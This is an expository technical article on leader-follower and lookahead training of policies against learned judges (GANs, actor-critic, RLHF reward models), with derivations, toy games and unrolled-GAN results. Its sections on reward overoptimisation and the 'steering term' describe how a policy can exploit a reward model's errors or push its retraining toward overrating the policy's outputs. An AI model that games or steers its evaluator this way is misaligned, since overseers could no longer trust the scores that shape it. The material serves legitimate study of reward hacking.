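# Leader-follower and lookahead training of a policy against a learned judge

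## Policies, learned judges and the order of moves

Leader-follower training is a way of training two machine-learning models together when one scores the other's outputs. The first model, the policy, produces outputs such as images, robot joint movements or answers to questions. The second, the judge, gives each output a number, and training adjusts the policy to raise that number. The judge keeps learning while the policy does, but most training procedures treat it as fixed when they update the policy. Leader-follower methods compute the policy's update using an estimate of how the judge will change in response.

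Both models are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. Training changes the parameters in small steps. At each step, a program computes the gradient, the direction in which an objective rises fastest, and moves the parameters along it to increase the objective or against it to decrease it. The step size sets how far they move.

### Three pairs

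Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, paired a generator with a discriminator, an arrangement now known as a GAN. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, say a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Its labels (the targets it learns to predict) cost nothing, because the training program knows where each sample came from: real samples get a 1, generated ones a 0. One formula covers both sides:

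$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to sample $x$ being real, and $G(z)$ is the sample the generator makes from random input $z$. Training moves the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. In practice the generator usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a stronger gradient early on, when the discriminator rejects nearly every generated sample. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both models can represent any function, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator returns 1/2 for every sample.

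Actor and critic are terms from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. The actor is the policy, which picks an action in each situation. The critic, the learned judge, estimates the return, which is the sum of the rewards that will follow, usually with later rewards counted for less. In the basic version set out in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021), training adjusts the actor to maximise the critic's estimate and the critic to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the return. The critic's training labels use rewards from the environment. Monte Carlo estimation lets the agent keep acting and adds up the rewards, while bootstrapping takes one observed reward and adds the critic's own estimate of everything after it. Because bootstrapped labels depend partly on the critic's own estimates, an error in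 one estimate spreads to others.

The third pair is a language model and a reward model. The language model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Training the language model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) write the policy's objective as the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. In iterative RLHF, developers periodically collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them, so the policy helps determine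 the data its judge learns from.

In all three cases, only the judge has direct access to the information that matters (real samples, rewards, human opinions), and the policy learns only from the judge's signal. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) made this point for the first two pairs and showed that a GAN is an odd special case of actor-critic. In this case, the environment randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one and gives a reward of 1 whenever the image is real, so the actor cannot affect the reward. GANs are adversarial because the actor learns to produce whatever patterns the critic has linked to reward, the reward does not follow, and the critic then lowers its estimate for those patterns. An ordinary critic or reward model is trained to be accurate, not to make the policy score badly. Its game with the policy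 is therefore general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. For this reason, much of what holds for GANs does not carry over to language models.

### The myopic update

The usual way to train any of these pairs is to alternate, or to update both at once. The policy's half of this is the myopic update. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the judge's, $J$ for the policy's objective and $\alpha$ for the step size, it reads

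$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta, \phi)$$

with $\phi$ held at its present value. Nothing in the formula registers that $\phi$ will be different in the next round, partly because of the change just made to $\theta$. The total derivative adds that missing effect.

In a GAN, the generator acts as the policy and the discriminator as the judge. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) observes that the best generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its output on the one point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

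Suppose the data contain two items, A and B, equally often, and the generator (the policy) currently produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. For any given generator, the best discriminator (the judge) returns $p_{\text{data}} / (p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{gen}})$, which is 0.45 for A and 0.56 for B. If that discriminator is frozen, the best generator against it produces only B. After retraining, the discriminator returns 1 for A and 1/3 for B, so the best generator now produces only A. This cycle can repeat forever. In this example, the discriminator's probabilities are exactly correct for the current generator at every turn, so training it more between the generator's steps would not change the outcome.

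Real training takes small steps, so each update is only a partial collapse, which can be enough for training to converge. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update, and the updates are small and act directly on the generator's distribution. In practice, updates change the parameters of a neural network, so the proof does not apply.

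A second problem is that critics and reward models are often wrong, and maximising a score that contains errors favours actions whose scores are too high. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the critic's estimate of each is off by a random amount that averages zero. The action with the highest estimate is very likely one that the critic overrates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a version of this for actors that learn by gradient steps. On two simulated walking robots, they also compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the policy collected over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were clearly too high. They describe a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor takes it more often, and the next update starts from that changed policy.

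The same thing happens with language models. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that policies trained against a fixed reward model pick up patterns such as longer answers, markdown formatting, certain phrases and emojis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier measured how optimising against a reward model can reduce quality. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. As they optimised language models against the proxies, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling (draw n responses, keep the one the proxy scores highest), the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where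 $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

More labels help, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore multiplies the achievable gain by at most about 1.4. Retraining the judge on the policy's new outputs slows overoptimisation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but the gains shrink from round to round. Gauthier and colleagues argue that when retraining is combined with myopic updates, the outputs the policy produces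 while exploiting an error can enter the training data and reinforce that error.

An inaccurate judge is not always harmful. If a reward model scores every response 3 points too high, it still ranks them correctly and the policy learns the right thing, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The harm comes from errors that favour whatever the optimisation selects.

### Leaders, followers and two equilibria

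Game theory has a vocabulary for two parties whose results depend on each other's choices. A player's best response is the choice that serves its own objective best, given what the other has chosen; for a judge, it means the parameters that training would reach if it ran to completion on the current policy's outputs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. In a zero-sum game where $x$ minimises $f$ and $y$ maximises it, $(x^*, y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

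$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*)$$

for every $x$ and $y$. This concept suits players who choose at the same moment.

A Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, applies to games in which players move in turn. The leader commits to a choice $x$, and the follower observes it and plays its best response $y$. The leader can work out this response in advance, so it picks the $x$ that leaves it best off given that response. In the zero-sum case, the leader minimises $\phi(x) = \max_y f(x, y)$. In the general-sum case, each player has its own cost, and the leader minimises its own cost at the follower's best response.

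The order of moves can change the result. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example $f(x, y) = \sin(x + y)$, where $x$ minimizes and $y$ maximizes. The result is 1 if $x$ moves first, because $y$ can then always reach a peak, and −1 if $y$ moves first, because $x$ can then always reach a trough. Since the second mover always wins, there is no Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, exists whenever $f$ is continuous and the players choose from closed, bounded sets. The order makes no difference when $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, but neural networks almost never give such functions.

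In a GAN, the solution is the data distribution if the generator leads and the discriminator replies, but the generator collapses if the discriminator leads, because its best reply to a fixed discriminator is the single point described earlier. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that simultaneous gradient steps do not favour either order and often behave as if the discriminator led. Work on language models has mostly cast the policy as leader. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, a 2024 method, as having the language model lead and the reward model follow. Zheng and colleagues tried both assignments for actor and critic.

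### A small game

One game is simple enough to solve by hand and already defeats the myopic update. It comes from Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*:

$$f(x, y) = -3x^2 + 4xy - y^2$$

The leader chooses the number $x$ to make $f$ small, and the follower chooses $y$ to make it large. For a given $x$, the slope of $f$ in $y$ is $4x - 2y$, which is zero at $y = 2x$. Since $f$ curves downward in $y$, this is the follower's best response. Substituting it gives $f(x, 2x) = -3x^2 + 8x^2 - 4x^2 = x^2$. A leader who takes the follower's reply into account therefore minimizes $x^2$ and chooses $x = 0$, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is $(0, 0)$.

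It is not a Nash equilibrium, because it depends on the follower, $y$, being able to respond to $x$. If $y$ is fixed at 0, $f$ becomes $-3x^2$, and any other value of $x$ is better for the minimiser than $x = 0$. The order of moves also matters, because if $y$ had to commit first, $x$ could make $f$ arbitrarily negative.

Now let both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, each holding the other fixed. The slope in $x$ is $-6x + 4y$, so the update is

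$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 6\eta & -4\eta \\ 4\eta & 1 - 2\eta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix determine whether repeated steps move toward $(0,0)$ or away from it. Both equal $1 + 2\eta$, which exceeds 1 for every positive step size, so the steps diverge, and a smaller step size only slows the divergence.

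A run with $\eta = 0.1$ shows the mechanism. It starts at $(1, 2)$, where the follower is already at its best response. The leader's slope there is 2, the same as the slope of the parabola $x^2$ at 1, so the first step is a good one and lands on $(0.8, 2)$. The follower's best response is now 1.6, but $y$ is still 2. This lag raises the leader's slope to 3.2, and the next two steps go to $(0.48, 1.92)$ and $(0, 1.73)$. Here $x$ has reached the right answer, but it keeps moving because $y$ is still far from 0. After ten steps the pair is at about $(-14.4, -8.3)$. If the follower instead moved all the way to $2x$ after every step, $x$ would shrink by a fifth each time. If it moves only part of the way, its steps have to be more than three times the leader's for small steps to converge, which in practice means a slow leader.

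### Honest outcomes and exploitation

Training against a learned judge raises a concern besides convergence. In the small game the equilibrium is by definition what one wants, but a learned judge's score is a proxy for the output's true quality, meaning the real return or what a careful human would think of the answer.

An honest outcome is a policy and a judge that together meet two conditions. First, no change to the policy raises its score while lowering true quality, whether the judge stays fixed or is retrained on the changed policy's outputs. Second, the judge's scores of the policy's outputs match their true quality, up to a constant added to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. The constant is allowed because reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores.

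For GANs, quality has to mean how close the generator's whole distribution is to the data distribution, because a generator that produces only one perfect face has failed. By that measure, the solution that Goodfellow and colleagues found passes. The discriminator's output of 1/2 is the correct probability, no change to the generator improves its score against that discriminator, and any move away from the data worsens its score once the discriminator has adapted. But an honest solution need not be a good one, since an actor stuck with a mediocre routine and a critic that values the routine accurately can satisfy both conditions.

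Exploitation is a gain in score that comes from the judge's errors or its learning process rather than from true quality. We can measure it using the average score of the policy's outputs minus their average true quality, after removing the harmless constant. When the policy changes and the judge then retrains, this gap can widen in two ways. The policy may shift toward outputs that the current judge already overrates, as with the emojis and the padded answers. Or training on the policy's outputs may change the judge's parameters so that it overrates those outputs afterwards. A gain that only corrects an earlier underestimate of true quality does not count as exploitation.

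A myopic update pursues only the first kind of gain, though it can achieve the second by accident. An update that anticipates retraining also includes a term for the second, called the steering term, which can be positive or negative. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this term is a corrective because it makes the policy discount outputs the judge currently overrates, whose scores retraining will lower. Yet in their derivation the term also rewards any output that would push the judge toward overrating it. The question is when anticipating the judge's reaction leads the policy to an honest outcome, and when it gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge.

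## The gradient of a policy that anticipates its judge

Unlike the myopic update, an update that anticipates the judge depends on how far the judge's parameters will move, after retraining, when the policy changes slightly. Measuring this by retraining the judge once for each policy parameter would take far too long. Calculus gives the same answer from the judge's current state, as long as the judge is already at its best response.

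### Deriving the total derivative

As before, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the judge's, and $J(\theta, \phi)$ for the objective that the policy's training raises. Let $L(\theta, \phi)$ be the judge's loss, the measure of error that its training lowers. The loss depends on $\theta$ because the judge trains on the policy's outputs. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the judge's best response, a policy that leads has the objective

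$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)).$$

At the bottom of a smooth loss the slope is zero, so the best response satisfies

$$\nabla_\phi L(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0.$$

This first-order condition holds for every $\theta$, so its left side stays at zero when $\theta$ changes. A change in $\theta$ affects that side directly, by altering the judge's training data, and indirectly, by moving $\phi^*$. The two effects must cancel:

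$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L + \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L \, \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = 0.$$

The first matrix contains the mixed second derivatives, which record how the judge's slope shifts when the policy changes. The second is the judge's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in its own parameters. If the Hessian has an inverse, the equation gives the judge's response:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L.$$

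The implicit function theorem justifies this step. If the slope is zero at some point and the Hessian there has an inverse, then near that point exactly one smooth function $\phi^*(\theta)$ keeps the slope at zero. Applying the chain rule to $F$ now yields the total derivative:

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J - \left(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L\right)^\top \left[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L\right]^{-1} \nabla_\phi J.$$

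The first term is the myopic gradient and the rest is the steering term. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) uses the full gradient for the leader in any game with two smooth objectives. Gauthier and colleagues derive it for a language model and its reward model.

We can compute the factors for the two-item GAN from the previous section, where A makes up half of the data and the generator produces A with probability $q = 0.6$. Suppose the discriminator's only parameters are $a$ and $b$, the probabilities it gives to A and B being real. Its best response is $a = 0.5/(0.5 + q) \approx 0.45$.

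The mixed second derivative measures how much a change in the outputs changes the slope of the judge's loss at its current fit. For $a$ it is 1.83, so when the generator makes more of A, the discriminator's loss begins to slope upward in $a$ and retraining will lower $a$. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and the sharper the curve, the less the parameter has to move to reach the new minimum. The curvature in $a$ is 4.44, so the response is −1.83/4.44, or −0.41. Raising the share of A from 60% to 61% should therefore lower $a$ by about 0.004, which matches the exact formula for $a$.

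The remaining factor, $\nabla_\phi J$, measures how the policy's objective changes with the judge's parameters when the outputs are held fixed. It is the only part of the steering term that comes from the policy's objective, and it determines whether the term remains nonzero once the judge has fully adapted to the policy.

### Why steering vanishes in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, the policy's objective $J$ equals the judge's loss $L$. At the judge's best response, $\nabla_\phi L = 0$, so $\nabla_\phi J = 0$ and the steering term is zero, leaving only the myopic gradient.

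Danskin's theorem is the version for games of what economists call the envelope theorem. *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (Danskin, 1967) studies a side that must choose its missile systems knowing that the enemy will see the choice and counter it as well as possible. The theorem lets the first side compute the gradient of its objective as if the enemy's counter were fixed, provided it is the best counter to the present choice.

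In a zero-sum game, then, anticipation only corrects the policy's gradient for a judge that lags behind. Consider the game $f(x, y) = -3x^2 + 4xy - y^2$, in which the leader $x$ minimises and the follower $y$ maximises. The follower's best response is $2x$, so $y$ moves 2 for every 1 that $x$ moves. At $(1, 2)$ the follower is at its best response and the steering term is zero. At $(0.8, 2)$ it lags, and the leader's myopic slope of 3.2 is too steep. The steering term of −1.6 reduces it to 1.6, the slope of $x^2$ at 0.8. At $x = 0$ with $y$ still at 1.73, where the myopic run overshot, the two terms cancel and $x$ does not move. With this correction and a step size of 0.1, $x$ shrinks by a fifth at every step, whatever the value of $y$.

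The correction is exact there because the game is quadratic. Fiez and colleagues show a similar result near an equilibrium of any smooth zero-sum game, where a small lag in the follower leaves the leader's total derivative unchanged to first order. They use this to prove that when the leader updates along its total derivative and the follower along its own gradient, every stable resting point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. In general-sum games, the follower's lag does affect the leader's gradient, and training can settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria.

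A fast judge's response can still matter in a zero-sum game, because the theorem equates two slopes at a point and doesn't cover large steps. *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also gives the curvature that a leader faces when the follower responds, which can differ even in sign from the curvature against a frozen follower. In the small game, the frozen curvature is −6, so $x = 0$ is a local maximum for the player trying to minimize. With the response included, the curvature is $-6 + 8 = 2$, and the same point is a local minimum. This is why a generator that jumps all the way to its best output against a frozen discriminator fails, although its first small step points the right way.

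### Why it persists in a general-sum game

Retraining the judge drives $\nabla_\phi L$ to zero. When $J$ and $L$ are different functions, nothing drives $\nabla_\phi J$ to zero as well. The steering term therefore generally remains however long the judge trains, so the leader has a lasting incentive to change the judge.

For example, suppose a critic adds a constant to every estimate, and that constant is one of its parameters. The actor's objective is the average estimate, so raising the constant by one raises the objective by one, even when the critic is as accurate as training can make it. The total derivative therefore includes a positive contribution from any change in the actor's behaviour that leads retraining to raise the constant. Whether a higher constant reflects better returns depends on the critic's labels and training data, which the formula does not specify.

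The incentive disappears if the judge's best response is the same for every policy. A reward model flexible enough to match the true quality of every possible response would have the same best fit on any training data that covered all of those responses. The mixed second derivative would then be zero.

Fiez and colleagues restate the known result that, if the follower always has a single best response, the leader does at least as well at a Stackelberg equilibrium as at any Nash equilibrium. The follower may do better or worse. When the policy leads, this guarantee applies to the policy's score, but the judge's error may be larger.

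The common training set-ups fall on both sides of the line:

| Pair | What the policy's training raises | What the judge's training lowers | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, minimax loss | $-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$ | the same quantity | zero-sum |
| GAN, non-saturating loss | $\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))]$ | $-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$ | general-sum |
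| Actor and critic | the critic's average estimate | the average squared gap between estimate and return | general-sum |
| Language model and reward model | the average score, minus the KL penalty | the error in predicting people's choices | general-sum |

In practice, the generator usually maximizes the non-saturating objective, $\log D(G(z))$. In the two-item GAN, with the discriminator at its best response, this objective gives the generator a myopic slope in $q$ of −0.20 and a steering term of −0.10. Both push the generator back toward an even split, so a steering term that persists can still help.

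Even the minimax GAN is zero-sum only if the generator's objective keeps the term for real data, $\log D(x)$. A myopic program can drop this term because the generator has no direct effect on it, but a program that computes the total derivative must keep it, because the term depends on the discriminator's parameters, which the generator does affect. In the two-item example, dropping it creates a steering term of +0.10 that cancels half of the myopic slope. Fiez and colleagues note that many adversarial set-ups are likewise general-sum because practitioners add penalties and other adjustments to one player's cost.

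### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation requires that the judge has a single best response to each policy, that this response varies smoothly with the policy, and that the Hessian of the judge's loss is invertible. A strongly convex loss, which curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. Gauthier and colleagues assume such a loss for their reward model.

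Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has infinitely many parameter settings with the same lowest loss. The loss is flat along the directions that connect them, so the Hessian has no inverse. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol et al., 2022) lists GAN discriminators among the models with this problem. Without an inverse, the equation for the judge's response has many solutions, because adding any movement along a flat direction to one solution gives another.

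When the judge has several best responses in a zero-sum game, they all have the same loss, so they are worth the same to the policy. In a general-sum game, judges that fit their data equally well can give the policy different scores. For example, adding 3 to every score from a reward model trained on comparisons leaves its loss unchanged but raises the policy's objective by 3. A penalty on large parameters, which Gauthier and colleagues include in the loss, can break such ties.

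Classical work breaks ties by assuming that the follower picks whichever tied solution is best for the leader (the optimistic convention) or worst for it (the pessimistic one). Vicol and colleagues find that neither assumption describes the solutions that the usual algorithms reach. The outcome depends on details such as whether the follower retrains from scratch or continues from its previous parameters, which keeps it close to its last solution. A formula that assumes a single best response can therefore predict a change in the judge that its actual training would not produce.

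One remedy is to treat the follower as a function instead of a list of parameters. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same predictions, and a squared-error loss is strongly convex in the predictions even when it is not in the weights. *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (2024) derives the leader's gradient on this basis. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to networks with more parameters than data, where both players minimise squared errors. The follower then has a unique best function, which returns the average label for each input. But the loss determines that function only on inputs that the training distribution covers. If a judge trains on the policy's outputs, its scores for outputs that the policy never produces remain undetermined, even though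 those scores matter when the policy changes.

The steering term is also hard to compute for a large network. The network's Hessian is too large to store or invert, so programs have to approximate the inverse.

### Where the idea came from

Zhang and colleagues trace gradient methods that use the total derivative in zero-sum games to work by Evtushenko in 1974. The same formula appears in bilevel optimisation, where the solution of one optimisation problem feeds into another. A standard example is tuning a training setting, such as the strength of a penalty, to improve the trained network. *Amortized Implicit Differentiation for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2021) proves the formula from the first-order condition, much as above, and *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) links bilevel optimisation to Stackelberg games, with a GAN's generator as the leader.

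Research on several learners in one environment also led to anticipation. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) had each player forecast the other's next strategy and take its gradient against the forecast. They proved that in games with two players and two actions each, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if the forecast looks only a short way ahead, even when only one player forecasts. Their update treats the forecast as fixed, so it has no steering term to account for a player's influence on its opponent's next strategy.

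Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added that influence. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent will take one gradient step and differentiates through the step. In the notation used here, with $\eta$ for the opponent's step size, the leader's gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J - \eta \left(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L\right)^\top \nabla_\phi J.$$

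As Fiez and colleagues observe, this is the total derivative with a step size in place of the inverse Hessian. It accounts for one step of the follower's learning, while the full formula assumes that the follower learns to completion.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two myopic learners learned to defect. Two LOLA learners cooperated by learning tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA learner played a myopic learner, the LOLA learner earned more. This last pairing most resembles a policy and its judge, because the judge is trained to fit labels and does not account for how the policy will respond.

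## Unrolled GANs: differentiating through the discriminator's next updates

Metz and colleagues explored the range between LOLA's single step and the full best response a year before LOLA appeared. Their method, which they called unrolling, simulates K future discriminator updates and differentiates through them before each update of a GAN's generator. It needs no inverse Hessian, and K sets the length of the lookahead.

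### The surrogate loss

Let $f(\theta, \phi)$ be the GAN's shared objective, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. The program copies the discriminator's current parameters, $\phi^0 = \phi$, and takes K gradient steps of size $\eta$ on the copy:

$$\phi^{k+1} = \phi^k + \eta \nabla_\phi f(\theta, \phi^k).$$

The generator then lowers a surrogate loss, the value of the objective after those K steps:

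$$f_K(\theta, \phi) = f(\theta, \phi^K(\theta, \phi)).$$

Afterwards the program discards the copy and updates the real discriminator with one ordinary step from $\phi$. At K = 0 this is standard GAN training. As K grows, $f_K$ approaches the loss against a discriminator trained to a local optimum by gradient steps. Metz and colleagues would optimise that loss directly if the computation were feasible.

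The gradient of the surrogate loss has two parts:

$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f(\theta, \phi^K)}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi^K}{d\theta}\right)^\top \frac{\partial f(\theta, \phi^K)}{\partial \phi^K}.$$

The direct term, on the left, is the effect of changing the generated samples while the simulated discriminator stays put. The steering term, on the right, is the effect of the generator on the simulated updates themselves. Its factor $d\phi^K/d\theta$ starts at zero and builds up one step at a time:

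$$\frac{d\phi^{k+1}}{d\theta} = \left(I + \eta \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} f\right)\frac{d\phi^k}{d\theta} + \eta \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} f.$$

Each simulated step carries forward the generator's earlier influence and adds more, because the generator's samples are part of the data for that step. The program records the K updates as one long calculation and runs backpropagation, the standard algorithm for neural-network gradients, from the final loss back through every update. This avoids writing out the matrices. In practice, Metz and colleagues unrolled Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient steps.

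Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested running several discriminator updates before each generator update. As with unrolling, the generator faces a better-trained discriminator, but its gradient contains only the direct term because the program treats the improved discriminator as a constant. The extra updates are permanent, whereas unrolling leaves the real discriminator unchanged.

The steering term is zero at K = 0 and goes to zero as K goes to infinity. At K = 0, there are no discriminator updates for the generator to influence, so $d\phi^K/d\theta$ is zero, and the remaining direct term is the myopic gradient against the current discriminator. In the limit, the steering term's other factor is zero by the envelope argument, and the direct term is the gradient against an optimal discriminator.

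Metz and colleagues unrolled the discriminator's updates only when training the generator. They argue that the discriminator overpowers the generator more often than the reverse, so letting the generator "see into the future" may balance the two.

### A few steps ahead in the small game

The game $f(x, y) = -3x^2 + 4xy - y^2$, with the leader $x$ minimising and the follower $y$ maximising, shows how much lookahead the leader needs to move in the right direction. The solution is at $x = 0$. At the starting point $(1, 0)$, the follower is far below its best response of $y = 2$. The myopic gradient in $x$ is $-6x + 4y = -6$, so the leader increases $x$ and moves away from the solution.

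Now simulate one follower step of size 0.1. The follower's slope is $4x - 2y$, so starting from $y = 0$ it moves to $0.4x$. Substituting gives $f_1 = -3x^2 + 1.6x^2 - 0.16x^2 = -1.56x^2$, whose slope at $x = 1$ is −3.12. That is better than −6 and still the wrong sign. The full best response, $y = 2x$, gives $x^2$ and a slope of +2, which is right. Between them the gradient changes like this:

| Simulated steps K | Follower's simulated position | Direct term | Steering term | Total |
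|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.00 | 0 | −6.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −4.40 | 1.28 | −3.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −2.10 | 2.00 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1.18 | −1.28 | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.34 | −0.62 | 1.76 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.14 | 0.77 | 1.91 |
| no limit | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Four simulated steps are enough to reverse the leader's direction, but the number needed depends on their size. With a step size of 0.01, it would take 35.

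Writing the game as $x^2 - (y - 2x)^2$ makes the follower's lag, $y - 2x$, explicit. Each simulated step shrinks the lag by a fifth, so K steps multiply it by $0.8^K$. The error in the direct term is proportional to the lag, so it shrinks by the same factor. The steering term cancels part of this error, and the remainder shrinks by the square of that factor, $0.8^{2K}$. In this game, the complete gradient with K steps therefore equals the direct term alone with 2K steps, as the table shows for the total at K = 5 and the direct term at K = 10.

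A first move in the wrong direction can still lead to convergence, because the real follower is moving too. If both players take simultaneous steps of 0.1, the pair still diverges with K = 1, but by about 7% a round instead of 20%. With K = 2, it spirals slowly in to $(0, 0)$, even though its first step from $(1, 0)$ goes the wrong way.

### What unrolling did for GANs

Metz and colleagues first tested unrolling on two-dimensional data from eight tight Gaussian clusters spaced evenly around a circle. A standard GAN put its output on one cluster at a time and kept moving between clusters without settling. With ten unrolled discriminator steps, the generator quickly spread out and converged to all eight.

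They then tested whether the steering term was responsible for the stability by blocking backpropagation through the simulated updates, which left only the direct term. At first, both versions needed three simulated steps to become stable. They suspected that the problem was so easy that the discriminator was almost at its optimum before every generator step, where the steering term vanishes. So they slowed the discriminator down to one update for every five of the generator's. The complete gradient then needed five simulated steps and the direct term alone needed ten, the same ratio as in the quadratic game. The match may be partly luck, since these networks are not quadratic, but the result suggests that the steering term helps when the discriminator lags.

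Training the generator against an ensemble of past discriminators takes less compute than unrolling, but it did not visibly help on the same clusters, and spacing the ensemble further back in time made training less stable. A discriminator's estimates are accurate only in regions where it has trained, and Metz and colleagues think the generator exploited regions where the old, frozen discriminators were wrong.

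The next test paired a recurrent generator, which draws a handwritten digit one column at a time, with an ordinary image discriminator. This mismatch makes the pair hard to train. Standard training collapsed and cycled through digit-like blobs, while training with 20 unrolled steps produced varied digits. The paper supports this comparison only with sample images.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* measures mode coverage on stacked MNIST, where each image has a random handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset in each of its three colour channels, giving 1,000 possible combinations, or modes. For each trained model, a classifier read the digits in 25,600 generated images, and the paper reports how many modes appeared at least once. It also reports the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the modes, which is 0 if all modes are equally common and about 6.9 if every image falls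 in a single mode. The networks were deliberately small, because a GAN of reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling.

| Simulated steps K | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes, discriminator ¼ the generator's size | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| KL divergence | 5.99 | 5.91 | 4.67 | 4.66 |
| Modes, discriminator ½ the generator's size | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |
| KL divergence | 2.58 | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.43 |

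With the small discriminator, ten steps raised the mode count more than tenfold. But the divergence of 4.66 is roughly what a generator would score if it spread its output evenly over nine modes, so most of the 327 modes turned up only rarely. With the larger discriminator, the gain was modest relative to the noise (the standard error of the 628 is 141), and a single unrolled step did not help.

Metz and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that unrolling effectively gives the discriminator more capacity, which matters most when it is weak. In the same table, doubling the discriminator's relative size without unrolling added about 600 modes, twice the gain from ten unrolled steps with the smaller discriminator.

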